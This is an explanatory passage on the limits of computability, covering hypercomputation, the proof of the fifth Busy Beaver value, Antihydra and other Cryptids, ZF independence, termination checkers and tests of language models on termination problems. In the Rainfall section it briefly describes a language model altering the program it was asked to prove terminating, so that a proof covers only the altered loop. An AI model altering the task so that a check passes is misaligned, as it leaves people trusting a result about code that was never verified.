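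The experimenter doesn't know beforehand how slowly to make the change, because the required time depends on the gap between the two lowest energies during the change, which is also unknown. Assuming that an ordinary computer can simulate any run of known length accurately enough, no program can calculate a sufficient time for every equation. If one could, an ordinary computer could solve Hilbert's tenth problem by simulating the run, without the quantum apparatus.

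Kieu's answer was to repeat the experiment with longer and longer times until one result came up more than half the time. He argued that only the lowest-energy state could do this, so the experimenter wouldn't need to know the required time in advance. *Hypercomputation* (2012), a later work with the same main title as Ord's, lists a rebuttal by Warren Smith with three counterexamples. Smith described small systems in which a different state comes up more than half the time, so the experimenter could conclude that an equation has no solution when it has one. Without a reliable test for when to stop, the procedure can confirm solutions, as an ordinary program already can, but it can't confirm that none exists.

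### Evidence without a proof

Broersma and colleagues find no evidence that anyone could build any of the hypercomputers they examined. The designs rely on infinite physical resources, unlimited precision, uncomputable information from outside, or physics that ignores relativity or quantum theory. These requirements are good evidence against the designs and make the physical thesis a reasonable working assumption for any machine that engineers know how to build.

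The failure to find a working hypercomputer is part of the evidence for the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, but it doesn't prove the thesis. *Provability vs. Execution* reverses this reasoning by using the thesis to explain the failure. Ord considers the evidence weak because physicists have had to revise their theories before and have done little work on whether hypercomputers are possible. Müller thinks that accelerating machines are impossible in the actual world, but he sees little hope of proving that hypercomputation is contradictory. No known theorem of logic rules out a device that exceeds a Turing machine, though no such device is known.

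Even if someone built a hypercomputer, there would still be functions that no device could compute, whatever the laws of physics turn out to be. Etesi and Németi point out that any device must have a finite description, and all the finite descriptions can be put in a single list. The functions these devices compute can therefore be listed too, but by Cantor's diagonal argument, no list can contain every function from whole numbers to whole numbers.

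## Exhaustive search: what the Busy Beaver numbers show

The halting problem is undecidable only because it covers infinitely many cases, and a correct list of answers exists for any finite set of them. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have been trying to find such lists for the smallest Turing machines. Their work shows how small a program can be and still be hard to decide, even when nobody designed it to be hard.

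The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game in 1962. The aim is to find S(n), the most steps that any n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape (all 0s). The count includes the halting step.

S(1) is 1. If a one-state machine doesn't halt at once, it moves to a neighbouring square, which is also blank, so it repeats the same move for ever. S(2) is 6. In state A, one of the machines that halt after six steps writes a 1, moves right if it scanned a 0 or left if it scanned a 1, and goes to state B. In state B, it halts if it scans a 1. If it scans a 0, it writes a 1, moves left and returns to A.

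| Steps taken | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 0 **0** 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 0 1 **0** |
| 2 | A | 0 0 **1** 1 |
| 3 | B | 0 **0** 1 1 |
| 4 | A | **0** 1 1 1 |
| 5 | B | 1 **1** 1 1 |
| 6 | halt | 1 1 **1** 1 |

Anyone who knows S(n) can decide which n-state machines halt when started on a blank tape by running each one for S(n) steps. But to prove the value of S(n), somebody must first show that every machine still running after that many steps runs for ever. No program can calculate S(n) for every n, but mathematicians have proved five individual values.

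| States | Possible rule tables | S(n) | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | follows at once |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 | Radó, 1962 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 | Shen Lin, 1963 |
| 4 | about 7 billion | 107 | Allen Brady, 1983 |
| 5 | about 16.7 trillion | 47,176,870 | the bbchallenge collaboration, 2024 |

Experts twice doubted that the list would get this far. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and Brady settled it twenty years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum.

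### Settling 181 million machines

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that Brady thought would never be found. It was produced by bbchallenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most of the contributors had no academic affiliation, and some were anonymous. A contributor known as mxdys released the proof in spring 2024.

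The proof starts with an empty rule table and fills in rules only as machines reach them, so it does not have to check all 16.7 trillion tables separately. A machine that reaches a missing rule halts there, and the search then tries every possible rule in that place. If a machine runs for ever without reaching some of its missing rules, those rules can stay blank. For example, if the first rule is "write 0, move right, stay in state A", the machine moves right for ever whatever the other nine rules are, so this one case covers about 794 billion tables. The search also skips most machines that differ only in the names of their states or are mirror images of others. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt.

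The collaboration wrote programs called deciders to determine whether these machines halt. A decider always stops and outputs "halts", "runs for ever" or "don't know". The halting theorem allows such a program because it is sound but incomplete, meaning that its definite answers are correct but it doesn't always give one.

| Method | Number of machines |
|---|---|
| Run the machine for a limited time and look for loops | 175,373,810 |
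| Track a small window of the tape (the n-gram decider) | 6,005,142 |
| Treat repeated blocks on the tape as having any length | 6,577 |
| Check a certificate that somebody found beforehand | 40 |
| Run the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Convert it to a machine with a known proof | 24 |
| Prove the individual case | 13 |

The machines that halt were easy to settle. All but 12,459 of them stop within 130 steps, and all but 183 within 4,100, which fits Calude and Stay's claim that most programs stop quickly or never halt. Most of the machines that run for ever also behave simply. They either return exactly to an earlier situation or repeat the same pattern of moves while drifting along the tape.

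### How one decider works

The n-gram decider can settle machines that run for ever without ever repeating themselves. This three-state machine is an example:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move left, go to B | write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move left, stay in B |
| C | halt | write 1, move right, go to A |

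The machine sweeps back and forth over a block of 1s and adds another 1 each time it reaches an end. The block keeps growing, so no configuration recurs. The machine would halt only if it scanned a 0 in state C.

In its simplest version, the decider tracks only the scanned square and one square on each side. This window starts as 0 0 0, with the machine in state A. The machine writes a 1, moves one square left and enters state B, and the window moves with it. The middle and right squares are now 0 and 1. The left square has just entered the window, so the decider considers every symbol it could hold. These are 0, because the tape started blank, and any symbol that has previously left the window on that side.

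The decider does the same for every window it generates, until no new ones appear. For this machine, it finds 11 of the 24 possible windows. In every window with state B, the right square holds a 1, because the machine always writes a 1 before moving left. The machine enters state C only by moving right from state B, so in state C it always scans that 1. No window has state C scanning a 0, so the machine never halts.

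Two of the 11 windows never occur when the machine runs. One of them has state A scanning a 0 between two 1s. These extra windows can't cause a wrong answer, because the list still includes every window that does occur. If no window on the list leads to halting, the machine runs for ever. If one does, the decider returns "don't know", because that window might never occur.

This simplest version settled 3,291,498 of the five-state machines. Other machines required longer windows, or a record of the states the machine had been in on earlier visits to each square.

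### The last thirteen machines

The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, so contributors had to write a separate proof for each. The programmer Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, had already picked out all thirteen in 2003. Skelet #1 starts repeating a pattern as it drifts along the tape, but only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. A computer that ran 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 10²⁶ years to reach that point. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found the pattern with a simulator that skips over long stretches of the run. Skelet #10 keeps two counters that represent whole numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers, and would halt if the counters ever went out of sync. Skelet #17 was the last machine to be solved, and its proof takes almost 7,000 lines.

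Those lines are written in Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The full proof of S(5) is also in Coq. It shows that the deciders are sound, and Coq then runs them on all 181,385,789 machines. A reader who trusts Coq only has to check the statement of the theorem and its definitions, which fit in a 121-line file. Brady's proof for four states was harder to check because he settled the last machines by studying printouts until he was satisfied that none would stop. The Coq proof confirms his value of 107.

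Brady's prediction about S(5) was wrong, but this doesn't conflict with the halting theorem. The theorem rules out only a fixed collection of deciders that settles machines of every size. Three deciders were enough for four states, while five states required two more methods and thirteen individual proofs. This fits Turing's 1936 remark that people might keep needing new methods.

### The jump at six states

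Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). One reason is its size. The current six-state record-holder halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, in Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers.

A single arrow means an ordinary power, so 2↑3 is 2³, or 8. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 2↑↑4 is a tower of four twos, 2^(2^(2^2)), which equals 65,536. Three arrows repeat the double-arrow operation:

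- 2↑↑↑3 is 2↑↑(2↑↑2), which is 2↑↑4, or 65,536.
- 2↑↑↑4 is a tower of 65,536 twos.
- 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is 2↑↑↑4.

No computer could run this machine until it halts. Contributors instead proved in Coq that it halts, and estimated how many steps it takes from arithmetic rules that summarise its behaviour. Another six-state machine might run even longer before halting, and might be very hard to recognise.

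The other reason is that some six-state machines are Cryptids. A Cryptid is a small machine whose halting question comes down to a compact, open arithmetic problem that mathematicians believe is hard. No five-state machine turned out to be one, which Blanchard and colleagues call surprising and lucky. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) count 18 recognised six-state Cryptids as of August 2026.

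### Antihydra

The best-known six-state Cryptid is Antihydra. From time to time, its tape holds a row of a ones, then a single 0, then a row of b ones, and the machine is in state E on the blank square just after them. If we call this situation A(a, b), three rules describe everything that follows:

- If b is an even number 2k, the machine goes on to A(a + 2, 3k + 2).
- If b is an odd number 2k + 1 and a is at least 1, it goes on to A(a − 1, 3k + 3).
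- If b is odd and a is 0, it halts.

Antihydra reaches A(0, 4) after 11 steps on a blank tape. The table starts from that configuration and uses the exact step counts that Dos Santos and colleagues give for each rule.

| Steps taken | Situation | Value of b | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | A(0, 4) | even, k = 2 | A(2, 8) |
| 58 | A(2, 8) | even, k = 4 | A(4, 14) |
| 169 | A(4, 14) | even, k = 7 | A(6, 23) |
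| 419 | A(6, 23) | odd, k = 11 | A(5, 36) |
| 919 | A(5, 36) | even, k = 18 | A(7, 56) |

The value of a goes up by 2 whenever b is even and down by 1 whenever b is odd. The machine halts if b is odd when a is 0, which can happen only if the odd values of b so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

Adding 4 to each value of b gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, and so on, where each number is one and a half times the one before, rounded down. The halting question for Antihydra can therefore be stated without Turing machines. As this sequence continues, will the count of odd numbers so far ever be more than twice the count of even ones?

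Antihydra almost certainly never halts. If odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, the score would rise by half a point per round on average, and the chance of it ever falling a point below its present level would be about 0.618. The score is already above a billion, so Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of Antihydra ever halting at about 10 to the power −224,394,395. But this isn't a proof, because the sequence isn't random and each number completely determines the next. Blanchard and colleagues point out that poor models of this kind have produced a 100 per cent chance of halting for machines that provably never halt.

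Antihydra's halting question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. In 1972 the mathematician John Conway proved that no program can decide, for every rule in a broad family of similar rules, whether a given starting number ever reaches 1. His proof doesn't make Antihydra undecidable, because it concerns a whole family of rules and Antihydra is a single machine. Whether Antihydra halts is still an open question, like whether the Goldbach program halts, and a new idea could settle it.

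### Famous conjectures as small machines

Many famous conjectures can also be written as halting questions for small machines. This works when a conjecture claims that every whole number passes some test that a program can always finish. The machine tries the numbers in turn and halts if one fails. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, and the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, can be restated in it.

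The first explicit machines, built by Adam Yedidia, had 4,888 states for Goldbach's conjecture and 5,372 for the Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson announced in 2016 in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. Within weeks, Aaronson reported in *Three announcements* that he, Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear had a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. In November 2024, Yijun Leng reported in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* that 25 states were enough for Goldbach's conjecture. Leng's construction has a formal proof in Lean, another proof assistant.

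In principle, knowing S(25) would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, because it is a safe waiting time for the 25-state Goldbach machine. No computer could run the machine for that long, since S(25) is vastly larger than 2↑↑↑5. Proving the value of S(25) is also at least as hard as settling the conjecture, because any proof would have to establish whether the Goldbach machine halts.

A Turing machine with only 15 states can be built to halt only if it finds a counterexample to a hard conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that every power of 2 greater than 2⁸ has at least one 2 among its base-3 digits.

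### Where ZF can no longer fix the value

In 2016, O'Rear built a machine with 748 states that works through every possible proof in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever.

Suppose ZF could prove that S(748) is some particular number N. ZF can prove the result of any finite computation, so it could also prove that O'Rear's machine is still running after N steps. From these two facts, it could prove that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(748).

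S(748) is still a definite whole number, and its value might be provable from stronger axioms, but for some larger n the value of S(n) would be unprovable from those axioms too. The argument also applies to every n above 748, since we can add unused states to O'Rear's machine.

Several people have since claimed smaller machines that would do the same job. Aaronson, in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, credits Johannes Riebel with a reduction to 745 states. Rohan Ridenour claimed 636 in 2024 and Andrew Wade 432 in 2025, but Blanchard and colleagues described both results as awaiting verification. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* cites only code for these two, and warns readers not to assume that an entry has been formally verified unless it links to the verification. Its newest entry, dated 11 October 2026, is a claim of 335 states that cites a chat forum. For now,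 748 is a safer figure to quote than 636, 432 or 335.

Nearly all of these machines omit ZF's axiom of Regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves. The argument still holds because the smaller set of axioms is consistent exactly when ZF is, as a contributor to BusyBeaverWiki's *Talk:Logical independence* notes. The 7,910-state machine that Yedidia and Aaronson published in 2016 used a different method, based on work by the logician Harvey Friedman. According to BusyBeaverWiki, it depends on a result for which nobody has published a proof.

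The true threshold may be far lower than any of these figures. In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of S(20), and that Peano arithmetic, a weaker set of axioms that deals only with whole numbers, cannot prove the value of S(10). Nobody has proved either conjecture. In the comments on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, a reader asked what the new lower bound for S(6) meant for these estimates. Aaronson replied that he had no idea, but that he ought to lower his guess for the smallest n at which ZF cannot prove the value of S(n).

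### An AI system and the six-state holdouts

Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a study in October 2026 that applied AI to the machines nobody had settled, which the community calls holdouts. There were 1,094 with six states. The system looked for arithmetic rules like Antihydra's, and worked in four stages:

1. A program ran each machine for five million steps, compressed its tapes into blocks of repeated symbols, and picked out the 100 most common patterns.
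2. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro examined how the block lengths changed between one appearance of a pattern and the next, and wrote a short program to predict the changes.
3. The same model drafted a proof of each rule in ordinary mathematical language, then criticised and revised it.
4. A group of AI agents turned the rules and proofs into Lean, which checked them.

In the second stage, the model could also start the machine on tapes it chose. This was essential because the halting case may never come up in the observed run. In Antihydra's first few million steps, for example, b is never odd when a is 0, but the model can find the halting rule by running the machine on a tape with a = 0 and b = 9. In the fourth stage, the agents could correct faulty rules but couldn't change the machine's definition or starting position.

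The first two stages selected 50 promising six-state machines. The study produced complete sets of rules, with proofs in Lean, for eleven six-state machines that nobody had previously analysed in detail. Most of the eleven came from a later round, in which a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had access to all the earlier results and code. The study also proved rules for 15 machines that the community had already studied.

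The behavior of one of the eleven machines can be described by three numbers, (a, b, c), which are (5, 2, 0) after 100 steps. The next values are (8, 0, 1), (5, 2, 5), (11, 1, 4), (17, 0, 3) and (5, 11, 1). When b and c are both positive, each falls by 1 and a rises by 6. When only one of them is 0, other rules change the numbers. The machine halts if b and c are both 0 at once, but nobody knows whether that ever happens.

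The same is true of the other ten, since the study didn't settle the halting question for any of the eleven. Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call them Cryptids. Their definition requires only an exact, compact description and an unsettled halting question, whereas the community's also requires good reason to think the question is hard. Lean can verify the rules but not the judgement that a question is hard, so some of the eleven may turn out to be easy.

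Another version of the game uses Conway's language FRACTRAN, where a program is a list of fractions. According to Dos Santos and colleagues, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 produced proofs that hundreds of holdouts in this version never halt. The proofs settled every remaining program of size 21, and all those of size 22 except one family of Cryptids.

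## Tests on real programs: termination checkers and AI models

Software engineers use tools called termination checkers, which are similar to the deciders that settled the five-state Turing machines. Engineers use them to look for endless loops before running a program, because a device driver stuck in a loop can freeze a whole computer. A checker searches for a proof that the program stops and a proof that it can run for ever. If it finds neither, it returns "unknown".

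### Proving that a loop stops

The usual proof that a loop stops uses a ranking function, which turns the values of the program's variables into a whole number. The number must not be negative when a round of the loop begins, and it must fall by at least 1 in every round. The number can't keep falling forever without becoming negative, so the loop stops. For "while x > 0, subtract 1 from x", x itself is a ranking function.

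Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, discuss a loop that needs more thought:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If y starts out negative, x grows at first. No formula of the form ax + by + c is a ranking function for this loop. The formula's value falls by ay − b in each round, and if a isn't 0, some value of y makes that amount zero or negative. If a is 0, the value falls only if b is negative, but then by + c is below zero when y is large enough, even if x is still positive.

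A pair of numbers works instead. The first number is 1 − y when y is 0 or less, and 0 otherwise. The second is x. We compare pairs in dictionary order, so the second numbers matter only when the first numbers are equal.

| Rounds completed | x | y | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | (3, 3) |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | (2, 5) |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | (1, 6) |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | (0, 6) |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | (0, 5) |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | (0, 3) |
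| 6 | 0 | 4 | the loop has stopped |

The pair falls in every round, although x rises in the first two. A pair of whole numbers can't keep falling for ever without going negative, because the first number can fall only finitely often, and between those falls the second can too. (Like most work in this field, the argument ignores the maximum size of a computer's integers.)

Any loop that stops for all starting values has a ranking function, because the number of rounds remaining is one. Finding a ranking function is as hard as the halting problem, so checkers search limited families of functions. For example, a checker might consider only formulas of the form ax + by + c and use an equation solver to look for suitable values of a, b and c. It can therefore return "unknown" for a loop that stops, because the family contains no ranking function for that loop or the search takes too long.

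### Proving that a loop never stops

A program that returns to an earlier situation will repeat itself for ever, but many endless loops never do this:

```
while x is even:
    x = x + 2
```

If x starts at 4, it becomes 6, 8, 10 and so on. To prove that this never ends, a checker can look for a set of situations that the program can enter but not leave. The even numbers are such a set here, because every even x passes the test in the first line and adding 2 gives another even number.

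The Goldbach program must have either a ranking function or a set of this kind. If the conjecture is false, the number of rounds left is a ranking function. If it is true, the even numbers from 4 upwards are a set that the program never leaves. But proving that every number in the set passes the loop's test means proving Goldbach's conjecture, so a checker that can't do that has to return "unknown".

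The halting theorem implies that a sound checker sometimes fails to give a verdict. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) describes a checker that runs a program for up to 9 to the power 9ⁿ steps, where n is the combined length of the program and its input. It returns "halts" if the program stops and "runs for ever" if a situation repeats. If neither happens within the limit, it gives no verdict. The limit is already about 2 × 10⁷⁷ steps for n = 2. Engineers reduce the number of "unknown" verdicts by finding better proofs, since running programs for longer soon becomes impossible.

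### Languages in which every program halts

A programming language can accept only programs that are sure to stop, which avoids the need to check arbitrary ones. Programmers call such a language total. One example is the language of Coq, the proof assistant used to establish S(5). A function in Coq may call itself only on a smaller part of its input, such as a list without its first item. Since a finite input can't keep getting smaller forever, every function returns an answer.

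A total language can't include everything that ordinary programs can do. Suppose that somebody wrote, in a total language, an interpreter `run(p, n)` that returns the result of any program p in that language on input n. The same language would then contain this program:

```
program d(p):
    return run(p, p) + 1
```

If a total language, in which every program halts, contained its own interpreter, `run(p, x)` would return the result of program p on input x. We could then write a program d that takes a program p and returns `run(p, p) + 1`. Given its own text, d would return `run(d, d) + 1`. But `run(d, d)` is the result of d on its own text, so that result would have to be one more than itself. A total language therefore can't contain its own interpreter. We can write the interpreter in an ordinary language, and it will halt whenever we give it a valid program from the total language. So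 for every total language, there is a function that an ordinary program computes for every input but that no program in the total language computes.

This still allows many programs. Coq can define Ackermann's function because each recursive call lowers a pair of inputs in dictionary order, even though the function grows too fast for any program whose loops all have a number of repetitions fixed in advance. Coq can also define an interpreter with a step limit, which can be enormous.

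Coq rejects many functions that do halt, so programmers have to rewrite them or supply a proof that they halt. It won't accept a direct definition of the halving-and-tripling procedure in the Collatz conjecture, because nobody has proved that the procedure always reaches 1. The Linux operating system similarly runs users' small programs inside its core only if a checker can establish that they finish, so it rejects some harmless ones.

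### Proofs about large programs

Rice's theorem still lets people write a proof for one important program, however complicated.

One example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C match a mathematical specification. The computer-checked proof had about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years. It rules out crashes and several common security faults in the kernel's code, and it shows that every call to the kernel eventually returns. The kernel itself is supposed to keep running, so termination matters for individual calls. A program running on seL4 can still loop for ever. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

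CompCert, a C compiler by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy, comes with a proof that any machine code it produces behaves as the source program does, provided the source program has a well-defined meaning. In particular, CompCert can't turn such a program from one that stops into one that runs for ever. The proof doesn't establish whether the source program stops or does anything useful.

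In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported that they had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by compiling random programs. Every compiler they tested except CompCert sometimes produced wrong code. They found no such errors in the latest version of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

### Are most programs easy to decide?

Difficult programs are very rare in one standard model of computation, although proofs for selected programs don't show this. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that a fast program can correctly decide halting for a share of n-state Turing machines that approaches 100 per cent as n grows. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls problems with this kind of solution almost decidable.

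The proof relies on the tape having a left end, where the machine starts. If the machine tries to move left from the first square, it falls off and the computation ends without reaching the halting state. If the rule table is chosen at random and n is very large, the machine will probably enter a new state at each of its first few thousand steps, because there are so many states. The rule for a new state is as likely to move the machine left as right, so the machine moves as if each direction were chosen by a coin toss.

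A random walk of this kind is certain to fall off the tape eventually. Half of all instruction tables send the machine off at the first step. Among machines with many states, about five-eighths fall off by the third step and about 99 per cent within 6,400 steps. The checker only has to run an n-state machine for n steps to see whether it halts or falls off before repeating a state.

Almost all machines in this model are easy to decide because they break down before doing anything interesting. The proof doesn't work for a tape that is endless in both directions, like the one in the Busy Beaver game, and Hamkins and Miasnikov left that case open. There they could guarantee an answer for only about 13.5 per cent of machines, the share whose tables contain no instruction to halt. They called this dependence on the model unsatisfactory.

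The claim by Calude and Stay that most programs stop quickly or never halt also depends on the machine. They point out that somebody could build a universal machine on which the one-symbol program "1" tests the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who set the waiting time by program length would then stop the test almost at once. On the machine they prefer, the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture is 3,484 bits long, and the waiting time grows exponentially with length, so they consider it hopeless to test the conjecture this way.

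### How counting changes the answer

Valmari shows how easily a language designer could make the halting problem look almost solved. He imagines SpaciousC++, a version of the programming language C++ in which a program halts immediately unless its first half consists of spaces. Any C++ program still works with enough spaces added, so SpaciousC++ can do everything C++ can. But almost every long text lacks those spaces, so a checker that looks only for them is right nearly all the time. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result". Counting texts that aren't valid programs has the same effect, because most random strings of characters contain a syntax error.

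In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) exclude such padding by considering only languages they call optimal. In an optimal language, the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest in any other language. They prove that, for all large enough n, every halting checker for an optimal language gives a wrong verdict or none on at least some fixed fraction of the programs up to n bits long. The fraction depends on the checker.

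The proof uses the number H of programs up to n bits long that halt. Anyone who knows n and H can run all programs up to that length at once until H of them have stopped, collect the outputs, and pick a string that isn't among them. No program of n bits or fewer produces that string, so H can't have a description much shorter than n bits.

If a checker fails on only one program in 2ᵈ, counting its "halts" verdicts gives H to within about 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and roughly n − d more bits are enough to correct the count. If d could grow without limit, this method would describe H in far fewer than n bits, which is impossible.

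Bienvenu and colleagues also proved that the share of programs that halt does not approach a limit in these languages, so there is no single percentage of programs that halt, even within one language. The theorem allows a failure rate below one in a million, though, and it concerns random strings of bits. Finding out how checkers perform on code that people write requires collecting such code and testing the checkers on it.

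### Language models on 2,328 C programs

The International Competition on Software Verification, or SV-COMP, compares checkers on a public collection of C programs. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave five language models the 2,328 termination problems from the 2025 competition. Some programs are artificial tests of particular algorithms, and others come from real software. They average about 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and the longest has nearly 97,000.

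For each program, the model had to decide whether it stops on every possible input. About 66 per cent do. The competition's scoring punishes wrong verdicts heavily:

| Verdict | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | +2 |
| "Can run for ever", correct, with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Can run for ever", correct, without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Can run for ever", wrong | −16 |
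| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

Guessing "terminates" gains points on average only if the guess is more than 94 per cent likely to be right. A program that always answered "terminates" would be right about two-thirds of the time but lose an average of nearly ten points per problem.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers from each model for every program. They calculated two scores for each model, both averaged over 100 random draws from these answers. The first score used one answer per program. The second used ten and took the verdict that all the definite answers agreed on, or "unknown" if they disagreed. The first three models in the table with two scores, and Qwen3-32B, are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, while GPT-4o is not.

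| System | Single answer | Ten-vote unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (checker) | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer (checker) | 3,334 | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE (checker) | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum was 4,079. With unanimous voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came behind only PROTON, the winner of the 2025 competition. With single answers, both also fell below UAutomizer. Voting helps because it turns many wrong verdicts into "unknown", though it does the same to some correct ones. GPT-5's ten votes disagreed on 3 per cent of the programs, Claude's on 8 per cent and GPT-4o's on 30 per cent. But unanimity doesn't make a model sound, since ten answers can share the same mistake.

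The small gaps between the top scores warrant caution because the scoring formula gives four groups of programs equal weight, although one contains only 34 programs and another 1,820. Under this formula, a single wrong "terminates" in the smallest group lowers a score by about 550 points, while only 165 points separate GPT-5 from PROTON.

### Right verdicts without valid proofs

A witness is a description of an endless run that another program can check. In SV-COMP it is a graph, where points represent stages of the program and arrows represent lines of code. For the loop that adds 2 to an even x, the graph leads from the start of the program to the top of the loop. One arrow then enters the loop on the assumption that x is even, and another adds 2 and returns to the top. The validator, UAutomizer in this study, checks whether the program can repeat that cycle for ever.

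UAutomizer accepted a witness for only 41.4 per cent of GPT-5's correct "can run for ever" verdicts and 40.7 per cent of Claude's. The other models did worse. Many of GPT-5's witness graphs failed the check on their content, though none had formatting errors. The models might have done somewhat better in the official competition, which accepts a witness if any of several validators approves it.

The graph format may also understate how well the models analysed the programs. Sultan and colleagues took 40 short programs that can run for ever and asked for a formula describing exactly which inputs cause this. For the even-number loop, the correct formula is "x is even". Claude's first answer was correct 87 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when it had to produce a graph for the same programs. On 40 further programs with products or squares in their conditions, its success rate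 for formulas fell to 77 per cent. The most common mistakes were overlooking a condition that the program checks before the loop and giving only some of the inputs that make it run for ever.

### Longer programs and unequal budgets

Every model scored worse on longer programs. The programs GPT-5 correctly judged to terminate averaged about 4,400 tokens, while those it wrongly judged to terminate averaged about 13,500. Longer programs also tend to have more variables and more complicated control flow, so length itself may not be the cause. GPT-5 rarely failed on simple loops, arrays or recursion, but it failed on about 15 per cent of the programs with several threads, which run at the same time and can interact in many different orders.

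The models and the checkers also worked under different conditions. The competition gave each checker 15 minutes of processor time per program, on four cores with 15 gigabytes of memory. The language models ran on graphics processors or on their developers' servers, and each produced 46,560 answers. Sultan and colleagues accept that the results aren't comparable in the computing resources used. The answer lengths they report for GPT-5 also understate how much text it generated, because they leave out its hidden reasoning.

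The programs and their correct verdicts are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the models could also produce the input formulas, which nobody had published. That is good evidence against memorisation for the short programs in that test. They also cite the drop in scores on long programs, but this is weaker evidence because a model might remember short programs better than long ones.

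Their paper also refers to an earlier test. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, introduced the CWM model, which learned from records of how variables change line by line in more than 120 million Python functions. The team tested CWM and Qwen3 on Python functions translated from SV-COMP and another collection of termination problems. According to Sultan and colleagues, both models did well, and renaming functions and variables didn't lower the reasoning models' scores. CWM scored 1,491 points for single answers on the original C programs, which suggests that the translated functions were much easier.

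### Newer models with a checker attached

Li and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, but they didn't rely on the models' verdicts. Their system, Rainfall, asks a language model for a ranking function and accepts it only after a separate proof. The model may add code at four marked places in the program, to record the ranking value before and after each round and to state the conditions that it must satisfy. Rainfall then makes three checks:

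- The original code must be unchanged.
- The stated conditions must include everything in the definition of a ranking function.
- UAutomizer must prove that those conditions hold in every run.

If a check fails, the model receives an explanation and can try again, up to five times. The first check is necessary because a model can accidentally make the problem easier. In the loop with x and y, for example, it may replace x = x − y with x = x − 1 and offer x as the ranking function, which proves only that the altered loop stops.

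Rainfall, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved termination for 333 of 358 programs. PROTON 2.1, which won the 2026 termination category, proved 311, and the two together proved 346. On a subset of 170 programs, Rainfall proved 163 with GPT-5.5, 161 with DeepSeek and 160 with Claude Opus 4.7.

DeepSeek failed on nine programs in the subset. It had found correct ranking functions for at least three of them, but the proof checker, UAutomizer, needed more than the 60 seconds allowed to verify the functions.

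These results can't be compared directly with those of Sultan and colleagues. All 358 programs terminate and each has a single loop, so the test doesn't measure how well the newer models recognise endless loops or handle programs with several threads. Some programs also appear twice because the two source collections overlap. However, a wrong suggestion from the model can't lead to a wrong verdict unless the checks contain an error.

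### Benchmarks with known answers

A test like SV-COMP can include only programs whose correct verdict is already known. That excludes the Goldbach program and Antihydra, because nobody knows whether they halt. A high score is therefore no evidence of how well a termination checker or AI model would do on unsolved problems like these.

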